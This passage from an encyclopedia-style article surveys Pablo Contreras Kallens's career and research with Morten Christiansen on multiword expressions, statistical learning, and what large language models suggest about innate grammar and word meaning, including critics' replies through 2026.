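# Pablo Contreras Kallens: career and research on how language is learned

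## Education, posts and early research

Pablo Contreras Kallens is a cognitive scientist who studies how people learn and use language. Much of his writing since 2022 is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and what linguists and psychologists can learn from them. He and his co-authors have argued that a learner can acquire grammar from language input alone, that words get their meaning through culture and interaction, and that training on human feedback makes the models' errors more like people's. He wrote nearly all of this work with others, most of it with Morten H. Christiansen, who directs the Cornell University lab where Contreras Kallens earned his doctorate in psychology.

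Before Cornell, he was a doctoral student and research assistant at the University of California, Merced. In February 2022, *Models of Language and Multiword Expressions* (Contreras Kallens and Christiansen, 2022) listed his address as Cornell's Department of Psychology. By 2024 he was at Saarland University in Saarbrücken, Germany, according to a conference abstract from that year, *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like* (Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen, 2024). *Distributional Semantics* (Contreras Kallens and Christiansen, 2024), a journal article from the end of that year, lists his department there as Language Science and Technology. The Cornell lab listed him as an alumnus when it announced the article on 27 November 2024.

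He therefore probably finished the doctorate between early 2022 and 2024. Readily available public records do not include his first degree, the title and exact year of his dissertation, or any post in 2025 or 2026. He seems to have left Saarland University, since an October 2026 copy of the department's staff list, *Personen A-Z*, does not include him.

Christiansen's group at Cornell, the Cognitive Science of Language Lab, studies the evolution, acquisition and processing of language. Christiansen is a professor of psychology and co-directs Cornell's cognitive science programme. Haskins Laboratories, a research institute in New Haven with which he is also affiliated, lists methods ranging from computer modelling and text analysis to brain imaging and molecular genetics. A recurring idea in the group's work is that speech arrives quickly and vanishes, so a listener has to pack it into larger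 chunks before the next words overwrite it. Christiansen and the psychologist Nick Chater named this pressure the "Now-or-Never bottleneck" in 2016. Chunking was still the subject of a dissertation from the lab in November 2025, and it underlies the 2022 review of multiword expressions, Contreras Kallens's most substantial piece of research before 2023.

### The dispute over innate grammar

Children learn to talk within a few years, mostly without lessons, and can then produce and judge sentences they have never heard. Linguists disagree about what makes this possible. In the 1960s, Noam Chomsky proposed an innate grammar, also called universal grammar. On this view, children are born with knowledge or biases specific to language, and experience only tunes these to a particular language, such as English or Turkish. The argument for innate grammar is that children hear a limited and messy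 sample of sentences, and adults do not reliably correct their grammatical mistakes, so the sample alone seems to leave far too many possible grammars open.

The usage-based approach holds that children learn a language from experience with it, using general abilities such as memory, categorisation and pattern detection. In *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning*, Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2025) trace the modern debate over language learning to 1959, when Chomsky criticised the behaviourist account of language, which relied on stimulus, response and feedback. Both sides agree that children don't start as blank slates and that experience matters. They disagree about whether anything children bring to the task is specific to language.

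Statistical learning is usage-based researchers' main candidate for explaining what innate grammar was supposed to explain. It is the process of picking up regularities in what one hears or reads, such as which sounds or words tend to follow which, without being taught the rules. A simple example is finding the boundaries between words, which speakers do not mark with pauses. Suppose a child hears the syllable "hap" 20 times, and "py" follows it 18 of those times. The transitional probability from "hap" to "py" is 18/20, or 0.9. The child hears "py" more often, say 60 times, because it also ends "puppy" and "floppy". "Dog" follows it only three times, so the transitional probability from "py" to "dog" is 3/60, or 0.05. In "happy doggy", the probability therefore drops sharply after "py", where the first word ends. Experiments have found that young children use such drops to find word boundaries.

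A large language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical weights. Engineers train it on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and each poor prediction leads to a small adjustment of the weights. Given "the children were playing in the", a trained model assigns a high probability to "park" and a very low one to "sang". The network has to learn from examples, rather than from programmed rules, that a noun can follow "the" and a past-tense verb cannot. It trains on far more language than any child experiences. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues note that Meta trained Llama 3 on 15.6 trillion words and pieces of words, more than half of them apparently natural language. Even so, such a model looks like a test of how far statistical learning can go, and Contreras Kallens and his co-authors used it that way in a 2022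 essay and a 2023 letter.

Contreras Kallens had already worked with word statistics in a 2018 paper with the cognitive scientist Rick Dale, which used Latent Semantic Analysis. This method takes a table of which words occur in which documents and compresses it into fewer dimensions, so that words with similar patterns of occurrence end up close together. In 2024, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen cited the paper as a case where as few as ten dimensions were useful, although other researchers have kept several hundred. Dale and Christiansen had published together in 2004 on whether feedback helps people learn an artificial grammar, a question Contreras Kallens also addressed in his later work.

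### The 2022 review: words, rules and idioms

*Models of Language and Multiword Expressions* appeared in the journal Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence. Contreras Kallens wrote the first draft, and he and Christiansen revised it. In this review, they challenge an assumption so common that many linguists would hardly call it a theory.

On this assumption, knowledge of a language consists of a lexicon, which stores the words, and a grammar, which contains the rules for combining them. The psychologist Steven Pinker calls this scheme "words and rules". A speaker looks up "dog" and "barked" in the lexicon but assembles "the dog barked" each time. The scheme explains simply how a person who has heard a finite number of sentences can understand an unlimited number of new ones. It does not require an innate grammar, since children might in principle learn the rules. But Contreras Kallens and Christiansen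 point out that most accounts of acquisition that start from it also assume that much of the grammar matures from innate structures. Without a separate grammar, less of a speaker's knowledge would need to be innate.

Idioms were the first problem for the words-and-rules view. The meaning of "bite the bullet", "accept painful consequences", can't be derived from its words or the way they combine. Defenders of the view responded by moving idioms into the lexicon, as if each were one long word. The review finds this untenable because idioms keep some of their internal structure. "Kick the bucket" loses its idiomatic meaning in the passive ("the bucket was kicked"), but its verb can still take an ending, as in "kicking the bucket". "Make up your mind" keeps its meaning in the passive. Listeners also process an idiom word by word, and recognise it when they reach a key word. Early experiments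 had found that people understand idioms faster than comparable literal phrases, which suggested that idioms are stored separately. Jolsvai and colleagues later compared idioms with ordinary meaningful phrases, carefully controlling for frequency, and the advantage disappeared.

The review also considers formulaic expressions, a much larger class than idioms and harder to dismiss as marginal. These are conventional ways of saying things, such as "black coffee", "bride and groom", "in the middle of the" and "for whatever reason". Someone who says "the mother of my father is stricken by disease" instead of "my grandma's sick" breaks no rule but does not sound like a native speaker. Estimates of how much speech and writing is formulaic vary with the definition. One count found that about a quarter of the expressions in a film's dialogue were idiomatic or formulaic. Another found that formulaic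 choices filled more than half of the word slots in a set of extracts.

A third kind of estimate uses mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. The usual formula is log₂[P(x,y) / (P(x)P(y))]. If two words each make up one in every 10,000 words of a text, chance alone would put them side by side about once in 100 million words. If they actually occur together once in a million words, the ratio is 100 and the score is about 6.6. By this sort of measure, between 20 and 50 per cent of two-word sequences count as formulaic. The figure depends heavily on the cutoff the analyst chooses, but even 20 per cent is too large to be a marginal part of a language.

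### Evidence from adults and children

A pattern in texts need not correspond to anything in the mind. To connect the two, the review uses a test from Michael Ullman, who supports the opposing view. His declarative/procedural theory assigns words to one memory system and rules to another. It treats frequency effects as evidence of storage, because if people process an item faster the more often they have met it, they must have some record of it. A phrase that people assemble by rule should show no such effect of its own.

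In one experiment, Arnon and Snider gave adults four-word sequences and measured how quickly they could decide whether each was a possible phrase. They responded faster the more frequent the whole phrase was, and this held between low- and medium-frequency phrases as well as at the high end. A statistical model that treated frequency as continuous fitted the data better than one that divided phrases into frequent and infrequent. Studies of word recognition, free recall and brain responses have found similar graded effects of frequency.

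The gradient is evidence against the dual-systems view, a fallback position that several researchers of formulaic language have proposed. On this view, one system uses rules to build novel sentences and another retrieves familiar phrases whole. Its supporters point out that speakers pause less inside formulas, and that the last word of a formula evokes a smaller N400, a brain response that grows when a word is harder to process. But if there were two systems, a phrase would have to pass from one to the other at some point, and the experiments have not found such a point. Konopka and Bock also found that the idiomatic "pull off a robbery" made speakers more likely to use the same word order in a literal phrase such as "pull off my sweatshirt", which should not happen if people retrieve the idiom without analysing it.

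Frequency also affects difficulties that seem purely syntactic. English speakers usually find "the lawyer that the banker met" harder than "the lawyer that met the banker", a difference that linguists had explained by the structure of the clauses. Reali and Christiansen found that the order of difficulty reverses when the inner clause contains a personal pronoun, as in "the lawyer that I met". Such clauses are more frequent in actual use, and their difficulty even depended on how often the particular pronoun and verb occur together.

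The evidence from children is similar. Bannard and Matthews asked children to repeat short sequences that differed only in the last word, such as the frequent "sit in your chair" and the rarer "sit in your truck". The children repeated the frequent ones more accurately and faster. Arnon and Clark found that children were better at producing irregular plurals such as "teeth" after a familiar frame, such as "brush your", than without one. At around 12 months, infants' looking times already vary with the frequency of three-word sequences. Adults process phrases they learned early in life faster than phrases they learned later, even after controlling for how common the phrases are in adult speech. These results suggest that children learn some combinations whole and later break them into parts, whereas a strict words-and-rules account holds that children first learn words and then learn to combine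 them.

This is strong evidence against a single fixed cut-off between stored and assembled phrases. It is weaker evidence against any cut-off at all, because people differ in what they have heard, and averaging over many people with different thresholds would also produce a smooth curve. Frequency effects also may not show that phrases are stored. The review discusses a model by Harald Baayen and colleagues that reproduces phrase-frequency effects by adjusting connections between inputs and outcomes, without storing phrases. If that model is right, the review refutes Ullman's theory on Ullman's own premise but does not establish that speakers keep a record of all those phrases.

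### Can chunks replace rules?

Experiments show that people are sensitive to familiar sequences, but not whether a learner could get by on them. For that question, the review discusses computational models. The most important is the Chunk-Based Learner, which Christiansen built with Stewart McCauley. It takes in transcripts of adults talking to children and calculates a backward transitional probability for each pair of neighbouring words, which is the share of the second word's occurrences that come directly after the first. For "once upon" this is count("once upon") / count("upon"), which would be close to 1 in a collection of fairy tales. Where the probability is above average, the model joins the words into a chunk and stores it. To imitate a child's speech, it strings chunks together according to the transitional probabilities between them. It performed well on 29 languages of widely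 different types.

Chunks alone cannot account for everything that children say. A child who knows "I don't know that" may also say "I don't get that", but not "I don't know get". The usual explanation is that the child knows both words are verbs, but the review explains it through two kinds of frequency. Token frequency is how often a person has encountered an exact sequence, and it makes the sequence more fixed (hence "I dunno"). Type frequency is how many different sequences share a pattern. From "I have a car", "I have a sister" and "I have a degree", a learner can extract the frame "I have a X", with a slot for new material. When McCauley and Christiansen added such frames to their model, including "a little X" and "on X own", its performance improved in every language they tested.

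This is good evidence that a simple learner without a built-in grammar can get further than one might expect. However, the model works on sequences of words without representing their meanings, whereas a child uses words to get things, such as more milk.

The review bases its theory of the adult's knowledge on Construction Grammar, which the linguist Adele Goldberg did much to develop. Its basic unit is the construction, a pairing of form and meaning that can be any length and can contain open slots. "Dog" is a construction, and so are "kick the bucket", the passive, and "the Xer, the Yer", as in "the bigger, the better". Understanding a sentence means recognising which constructions it instantiates, much as one recognises an unfamiliar animal as a dog. On this account, there is no boundary between looking up and building, because both involve matching what one hears to patterns of varying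 abstractness.

Other linguists have loosened the old division between lexicon and grammar but kept productive rules. Ray Jackendoff and Jenny Audring put rule-like patterns into the lexicon, alongside words and stored phrases, and let some of them apply without limit. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen reject this too, arguing that it still needs a boundary between fully productive patterns and the rest, and that familiarity affects even relative clauses. The journal's front matter lists their review's two referees as Jackendoff and his long-standing collaborator Peter Culicover, who both had good reason to test it.

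The paper concedes that the words-and-rules approach is harder to replace than to criticise. It leaves open what a speaker's memory contains. Ben Ambridge proposed that people store only the individual utterances they have heard and handle new ones by analogy. Critics objected that even recognising "hello there" in two different voices requires abstraction, and Ambridge conceded much of the point. If speakers also store abstractions, nobody yet knows how many levels of them there are, or whether hearing a phrase once is enough to leave a usable trace. Meaning is a larger gap, because the account depends on constructions having meanings, but in most published examples a linguist has written those meanings in by hand.

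The review ends with supporting evidence from language models. It cites work in which models that predict the next word matched brain activity during sentence processing remarkably closely. The best-performing type included GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The review also notes that the larger GPT-3 could make factual errors and produce sentences with odd meanings, but hardly ever produced an ungrammatical one. It describes GPT-2 as using no words or rules, only transitional probabilities between items. This understates what the system does, because such a network represents each word in a way that depends on the whole sequence before it, and its weights carry implicit knowledge of syntax, as Contreras Kallens and Christiansen explain in their 2024 article. A network that starts without rules may still acquire something that behaves like them, so its success is clearer evidence against the need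 for an innate grammar than against the existence of grammar.

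## The claim that language models show grammar can be learned from input

In October 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiansen and Contreras Kallens argued to a general audience that language models had undercut the case for innate grammar (*AI is changing scientists' understanding of language learning*, 2022). In March 2023, they and Ross Kristensen-McLachlan repeated the argument for specialists in a letter to the journal *Cognitive Science*, *Large Language Models Demonstrate the Potential of Statistical Learning in Language* (Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen, 2023).

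The essay pictures innate grammar as a template. It might contain a "super-rule" for adding new material to a phrase, so that the child only has to find out whether the verb comes before its object, as in English, or after it, as in Japanese. The argument that a learner can do without such a template runs as follows:

1. A large language model starts its training with no grammatical rules or templates.
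2. It learns from text, by predicting the next word.
3. Nearly everything it then writes is grammatical.
4. A learner can therefore come to produce grammatical language without a built-in grammar.

This is a proof of possibility, so a single learner that reaches grammatical language without a built-in grammar is enough to refute the claim that none can, however odd that learner is. In the letter's abstract, the authors claimed only that this is possible and added that there is still much to learn about how humans acquire language. In the essay, Christiansen and Contreras Kallens also suggested that children do not need an innate grammar. A machine's success supports that suggestion only if the machine and the child are alike in the ways that matter for learning grammar.

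### The evidence of 2022

The main example was GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI trained on hundreds of billions of words from the internet, books and Wikipedia. Christiansen and Contreras Kallens conceded that its choice of words could be offensive and that it seemed to understand little, if any, of what it wrote. Their argument, like that of the 2022 review, relied on its sentences being nearly always grammatical. They gave no error rate, but anyone could check this by using the model, and it is no longer seriously disputed for English.

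They also described a study from the laboratory of the neuroscientist Uri Hasson, which compared people with GPT-2 as both guessed the next word in a story from the podcast This American Life. The people and the model chose the same word nearly half the time. Recordings of listeners' brain activity suggested that people, like GPT-2, predict from as many as 100 earlier words and not just the last one or two. The study tested people using a language they already knew, so it provides little evidence about how they learned it. People and the model could also choose the same word because both had picked up the topic of the story, rather than its grammar.

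Christiansen and Contreras Kallens raised the objection that GPT-3's training text was equivalent to about 20,000 years of human language experience. In response, they cited a preprint in which researchers trained GPT-2 on only 100 million words and found that it could still model people's next-word predictions and brain activity. They wrote that an average child might well hear that many words in ten years.

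That answer is partly fair, but the figure is generous. Day-long recordings of families, which the essay also cites, suggest that children hear roughly seven to ten million words a year. At that rate, a child hears 70 to 100 million words in ten years, and a four-year-old, who already speaks in mostly grammatical sentences, has heard at most 40 million. The small model was also reported to match people's predictions, but the argument requires it to have learned grammar.

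### What the models refuted

Showing that grammar can be learned from input matters because serious researchers had denied that it could be. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) collect several of these denials in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*. In 2015 a group that included Chomsky held that statistical methods could not tell "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from the ungrammatical "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" unless someone built formal structures into them. Some researchers who favoured statistical learning also had doubts. Nick Chater, Christiansen's long-standing collaborator, wrote with colleagues in 2006 that neural network simulations of language learning often scaled poorly.

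Ben Ambridge, whose theory of stored utterances came up in the 2022 review, discusses a 1979 argument by Steven Pinker in a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article. Pinker warned that a learner who grouped words by the words around them would make serious mistakes. After hearing "they must fish", "they eat fish" and "they eat rabbits", the learner would conclude that one can say "they must rabbits". Language models also learn from the words that surround each word, but they don't make this mistake. Ambridge would uninvent the technology if he could, but he considers it settled that grammar can be learned without built-in rules and thinks the only remaining question is how.

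Fluent output could come from memorised phrases and shallow tricks, so researchers have looked for tests that can't be passed that way. One test uses pairs such as "the keys to the cabinet are" and "the keys to the cabinet is", where the verb has to agree with "keys" rather than the nearer noun, "cabinet". GPT-2 always gave the correct verb the higher probability when the subject was plural, and did so in 79 per cent of cases when it was singular. People get about 85 per cent of such sentences right.

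A stronger test controls the text a model is trained on. Ahuja and colleagues trained networks on English-like text in which every verb stood directly next to its subject, so "agree with the subject" and "agree with the nearest noun" fitted the text equally well. On new sentences where the two rules conflict, the networks made the verb agree with the subject, as people do. They can't have copied this from examples, because the training text contained no sentences of that kind.

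The networks must therefore have been biased towards one rule before seeing any evidence that would decide between the two. Learning theorists call this an inductive bias, and every learner needs one. A smooth curve can be drawn through a set of dots on a page, but so can endless wild squiggles, and the dots alone cannot determine which is right. Large neural networks can represent almost any pattern, including a word-for-word memory of their training text, yet they generalise well, seemingly because training draws them towards simple patterns without ruling out the others. Theorists used to think that a good learner had to be unable to consider most of the complex patterns, which is roughly how innate grammar was supposed to help the child.

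The essay's claim that models learn to produce grammatical language from "linguistic experience alone" is therefore too strong. The letter's claim that they do so without a built-in grammar still holds, because a general bias towards simplicity is not a grammar, and the same kind of network can learn many things besides language.

### From the model to the child

The most direct reply to the letter came from Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024), in *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*. In a 2023 draft of the article, they describe two of themselves as working in usage-based traditions and the third in the generative tradition that Chomsky founded. They accept that the models contradict the claim that nothing could learn anything like language without a language-specific endowment, but they deny that this has any straightforward bearing on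 how humans learn language.

Their framework comes from the ethologist Niko Tinbergen, who distinguished four questions about any animal trait: how it develops in the individual, how it works, how it evolved and what it is for. A language model does part of what a speaker does, in that it can produce grammatical text, but it develops and works differently and shares no evolutionary history with speakers. The dispute over innate grammar is about development and mechanism, and they argue that a model's output is no more informative on those questions than a Cessna is about how birds came to fly.

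One difference between children and language models is the kind of input they get. A child hears intonation, sees gestures and faces, knows what is going on in the room, and takes part in conversation from infancy. A model trained on text gets none of this. Research has found that radio and television broadcasts, which children can't converse with, are poor input for learning a language. Writing is also not a neutral record of language, since only 4,178 of the 7,168 living languages have a writing system and no sign language has a widely used one.

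This objection weakens the inference from models to children, but it doesn't favour innate grammar. If children's experience is richer than text, they have more evidence to learn from than the model had, so they need less built-in knowledge. Cuskley and colleagues similarly suggest in the draft that a child's full experience might contain as much information as a model's huge body of text, though nobody has measured this.

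Contreras Kallens and his co-authors seem not to have published a reply to these criticisms, but they had conceded some of the points in advance. In the essay they denied that GPT-3 learns exactly as children do, and in the letter they acknowledged the models' limits in meaning and in using language appropriately. In their 2025 paper on interaction, they maintain the claim about grammar but grant that the models do not fully capture how humans acquire language.

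The other difference is the amount of input, which the 2023 draft puts at 10,000 to 100,000 times what a child receives. Connell and Lynott (2024), in *What Can Language Models Tell Us About Human Cognition?*, concluded that a model meant to help explain human thinking should train on no more text than a person could encounter in a lifetime. This is a strong objection to the claim about children, because a machine that learns grammar from a vastly larger sample doesn't refute the old argument that a child's sample is too limited to learn it from.

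### Models trained on child-sized input

The natural response is to limit how much text a model is trained on. Researchers cannot restrict a child's exposure to language for an experiment, and no animal can stand in for the child, as the computational linguist Isabel Papadimitriou pointed out to Quanta Magazine (2025). Since 2023, the BabyLM challenge has invited teams to train the best model they can on at most 100 million words, with a stricter category limited to 10 million.

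Huebner and colleagues trained an earlier model, BabyBERTa, on ten passes over five million words of speech to children, which they considered roughly the experience of a six-year-old. According to the draft by Cuskley and colleagues, BabyBERTa compared well with RoBERTa, a standard model of the same design, on agreement and on which verbs take which objects. It did much worse on where words like "ever" may appear and on islands, the parts of a sentence that a question word cannot be moved out of. (English speakers reject "What did you meet the man who bought?", although its meaning is clear enough.) Both models were less accurate on the structure of questions than most two-year-olds.

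A modest amount of child-directed speech is therefore enough to learn a good deal of grammar. But the small model, BabyBERTa, fell short on islands, which are among the phenomena that linguists most often cite as evidence for innate grammar. Better small models have followed since BabyBERTa came out in 2021, but in 2026 Futrell and Mahowald, who are sympathetic to language models, still wrote that the models need orders of magnitude more language than children do.

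They deny that a missing innate grammar explains the gap. Researchers have repeatedly built sentence structure into neural networks, and these networks learn somewhat faster but still far less efficiently than a child. Jeffrey Bowers, a critic of the models, reports a similar result: a recent attempt to give a network something like universal grammar did not much reduce the amount of data it needed. Other possible explanations include the lack of a better general learning method and of the sights and sounds that accompany speech. The gap shows that the models lack something, but gives little indication of what it is.

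Models also differ from children in the order in which they learn. Wang (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models*, found that they begin with the most abstract statistical patterns, over-generalise from the start and only later narrow their generalisations. Children over-generalise too, as when they say "goed", but in the 2022 review Contreras Kallens and Christiansen described them as starting from specific familiar sequences and working towards abstract frames. If Wang is right, models learn in the opposite order. They could still prove that grammar is learnable, but they would be poor evidence for the usage-based account of how children learn it.

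### Piantadosi's stronger claim

Critics often answer the letter together with a bolder paper that the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi circulated in 2023. Piantadosi argued that modern language models refute Chomsky's whole approach to language and are better theories of human linguistic ability than anything generative linguists have produced. Roni Katzir replied, as did Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz. Much of their criticism does not apply to the letter, in which Contreras Kallens and his co-authors present the models as a way to measure how far statistical learning can go.

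One of Katzir's objections is that language models do not separate what speakers know about grammar from what their memory can handle. Most people give up on "The nurse that the patient that the doctor saw thanked left". Linguists usually say that English grammar allows the sentence but people cannot hold enough of it in memory to understand it. Failing to make this distinction is a serious defect in a theory of human knowledge, but it does not undermine a demonstration that a machine can learn to write grammatically.

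Katzir also objected that language models estimate how probable a sentence is, which is different from whether it is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald give an example. GPT-2 assigns the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, making the ungrammatical sentence about 64 times as likely, because its words are more common. This does not undermine the letter, which assumed that the models write grammatically and did not equate grammar with probability. The agreement tests avoid the problem by comparing the probabilities of two verb forms in the same sentence.

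The argument from Kodner, Payne and Heinz about the quantity of input does apply to the essay. Piantadosi had responded to the difference between a child's input and a model's partly by predicting that methods for training on small datasets would improve. Neither that prediction nor the claim that children need no innate grammar can refute anyone, although the essay did cite the 100-million-word study as evidence for the latter.

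In 2025 Katzir, with Ziv, Lan and Chemla, proposed a more limited use for the models, as proxies for theories. If a theory holds that children learn a certain pattern with general abilities alone, a language model can stand in for such a learner. If the model fails to find the pattern in far more text than any child hears, that is evidence against the theory. Success with a realistic amount of text is evidence for it.

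Ármannsson and colleagues tested leading language models from 2024 on a pattern of Icelandic gender agreement that children seem to master from 20 million words or fewer. Native speakers accepted 99 per cent of the correct sentences and 0.3 per cent of the incorrect ones. The best model reached 57 per cent accuracy, and almost all the others did worse than chance, although a collection of about 2.6 billion Icelandic words is available online. This is an exception to the premise that models write grammatically, which rests mostly on evidence from English. It is weaker evidence for innate grammar, because the models were trained on far more English than Icelandic and may have applied English patterns to it.

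### The 2026 exchange

Futrell and Mahowald's article appeared in Behavioral and Brain Sciences, which prints long articles together with responses and a reply. It drew 25 commentaries. Neither Contreras Kallens nor Christiansen led any of them, although they had raised the same questions in 2022.

Several commentators discussed "impossible" languages, which break patterns that all human languages seem to follow, for instance by reversing part of every sentence. Chomsky holds that children could not learn such a language normally, and that we can learn nothing about children from a machine that learns it as easily as English. Futrell, Mahowald and colleagues had found in 2024 that a model learned real English faster than any of the impossible versions they tried. Bowers and Jeff Mitchell object that only the versions with shuffled words were much harder to learn, while several others were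 almost as easy as English. Both descriptions can be accurate, but Bowers and Mitchell's counts more against the idea that models share human biases.

In their reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) question whether people would pass the test. They cite a 2003 experiment in which adults learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. Johan Bolhuis and colleagues cite the same experiment for the opposite conclusion, because the volunteers' brains responded differently to the impossible rules. The outcome matters less to the 2023 letter's argument than either side's tone suggests, because a learner that could master every impossible language would still have learned English without a built-in grammar.

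In *Are Language Models Models?*, the linguist Philip Resnik (2026) doubts that language models are models of human cognition at all. He considers them good candidates for research tools but thinks that calling them cognitive models feeds the hype. He imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything humans have written, and asks why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours. Futrell and Mahowald answer that hard problems tend to have few solutions, so different systems may converge on the same one, and that linguists would be negligent not to examine the aliens. Their first point is a conjecture, and they accept that only further work on the models' inner workings can settle it.

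Some of the sharpest criticism came from usage-based linguists, who might have been expected to welcome the models. Bastian Bunzeck and colleagues, including Elena Lieven, a leading researcher on children's language, argue that a system that never uses language to do anything cannot show that a theory about language use is right. They cite a study of Finnish and Polish in which a computational model learned "you" verb forms before "I" forms because "you" was more common in the input. The children learned "I" first, presumably because they wanted to talk about themselves. Christiansen and Contreras Kallens ended their 2022 essay by urging adults to draw children into conversation as much as possible. This advice is sensible, but it cannot be based on GPT-3, which learned its grammar without a conversation partner.

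Futrell and Mahowald draw a narrower conclusion about innate grammar than the essay does. They think the models show that the biases a learner needs can be soft preferences, many of them useful well beyond language, rather than the strict grammatical rules linguists had looked for. They add that some human biases may well be innate, and even specific to language.

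## Meaning as a product of culture and interaction

A learner can produce grammatical sentences without knowing what they mean. The 2023 letter *Large Language Models Demonstrate the Potential of Statistical Learning in Language* conceded that the models had "clear semantic and pragmatic limitations" and based its argument on grammar. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen addressed meaning in their 2024 article on distributional semantics, written for a journal issue honouring Nick Chater, who helped start this line of research in the early 1990s. Christiansen was one of the issue's two editors.

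Distributional semantics is the study of word meaning through the contexts in which words occur. It builds on the linguist J. R. Firth's observation in the 1950s that a word's meaning limits which other words appear near it. If so, words with similar meanings should have similar neighbours, and a researcher can estimate how similar two words are in meaning without defining either.

### How word vectors work

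Suppose someone counts how often "coffee", "tea" and "car" occur near the words "drink", "cup" and "road" in a small collection of texts:

| | drink | cup | road |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| tea | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Each row is a vector, a list of numbers that marks a point in space. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

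The top half multiplies the two numbers in each column and adds the results. The bottom half multiplies the lengths of the two vectors, where each length is the square root of the sum of that vector's squared counts. "Coffee" has a length of √(8² + 6² + 0²) = 10, "tea" also has 10, and "car" has 5. Coffee and tea score (48 + 48 + 0) / (10 × 10) = 0.96, and coffee and car score (0 + 18 + 0) / (10 × 5) = 0.36.

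With counts like these, the score runs from 0, for words that share no contexts, to 1, for words that occur in the same contexts in the same proportions. The 0.36 comes entirely from "cup", perhaps because cars have cup holders. Doubling every count for "coffee" would not change its scores, so a word does not score as similar to others just because it is common.

In 1993, Redington, Chater and Finch applied this idea to 2.1 million words of speech to children. For each of the 1,000 most frequent words, they counted how often 150 common context words appeared in each of the two positions before it and the two after it, which gave 600 numbers per word. When they grouped words with similar numbers, nouns, verbs and other word classes emerged, although they had not given the program any word classes. A later analysis grouped "playdough" with foods, apparently because adults talk to toddlers about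 both in similar ways.

Later models learned their vectors by predicting words instead of counting them. In word2vec, a small neural network from 2013, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Large language models compute a new vector for each use of a word, so "ape" has a different vector in a sentence about an ape eating a banana than in "the fighter went ape mode". Vectors predict how similar people judge two words to be, and how much reading one word speeds up their response to the next.

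### The grounding objection

None of this connects the word "coffee" to the drink. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, compared this difficulty to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen describe the same problem for word vectors. Someone who knows "cat" only as a word2vec vector could look up its nearest neighbour and find "cats", then "felines", then "cats" again, and still be unable to pick out a cat.

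*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad's original target was symbolic AI, programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He hoped that neural networks would be part of the solution. ChatGPT is a neural network, but in *Language writ large* (2025) Harnad still denies that it understands, because it has not connected words to things by perceiving and handling them. He admits that its abilities surprised him, and suspects that regularities inherent in language at a very large scale help it.

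Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made the objection more precise. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to get across or get done. Understanding an expression is getting from e to i. A text contains only the expressions, so they argue that a system gets no evidence about the intents, however much text it processes. (Koller worked in the same Saarland department that Contreras Kallens later joined.)

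They illustrate this with two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and then cuts in and poses as one of the speakers. It handles small talk well. When the other speaker describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the reply "Cool idea, great job!" is enough because she makes sense of it herself. Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't give a useful answer because it has never connected the words "bear" or "sticks" with anything.

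As a prediction about behaviour, this has not held up. Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 the bear question and got a useless reply, but current chatbots answer such questions sensibly. These chatbots are not a clean test, since developers also train many of them on images and on human feedback, which steers a model towards a community's preferences. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning from data that goes beyond plain text. Their argument from the definition of meaning depends on accepting that definition, not on how well the octopus performs.

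### Public meanings and private concepts

Contreras Kallens and Christiansen use the term "distributional paradox" for the fact that the models predict much of what people do with meaning even though they leave out the body and the physical world. They think the paradox arises because researchers confuse the meaning of a word in a language with the concepts in a person's mind.

Contreras Kallens and Christiansen object to the common view that "cat" has meaning because speakers map it onto a mental concept, CAT, which in turn is about cats. They argue that a child who learns words by attaching them to concepts must already have some concepts. The philosopher Jerry Fodor accepted that these would have to be innate, but Contreras Kallens and Christiansen reject innate concepts, just as they reject the need for an innate grammar. They also object that the view separates learning words from learning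 about the world, even though a child hears "cat" while watching and stroking one.

Elman, and later Lupyan and Lewis, proposed instead that a word is a cue that activates whatever a person associates with it, including other words, sights and sounds. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen prefer this as an account of how language relates to thought, but they deny that these associations are the word's meaning, because the associations differ too much between people. "Cat" may remind one person of a childhood pet and another of an allergy, and the two can still talk about cats.

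Their own account starts from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who argued in 1950 that people, not words, do the referring. The meaning of an expression is the general directions for using it to refer. The meaning of "my cat", for example, includes no particular animal, only the direction that each speaker use the phrase for their own cat.

People learn such directions through conversations in which they work out with a partner what each of them is talking about. No two people have had the same conversations, but members of a community have had enough similar ones to understand each other. Culture makes the results stable. Over generations, usage changes under pressure to be easy to learn and useful for communication, and it settles around patterns called cultural attractors. Meanings are, at least in part, these shared patterns, and in this sense they are "not in the head", as the philosopher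 Hilary Putnam put it.

The argument against the cue view has a weak point, because Contreras Kallens and Christiansen concede that people's experiences of language overlap only partially. If that partial overlap is enough for communication, a partial overlap in what people associate with cats might be enough too.

### Language models as records of usage

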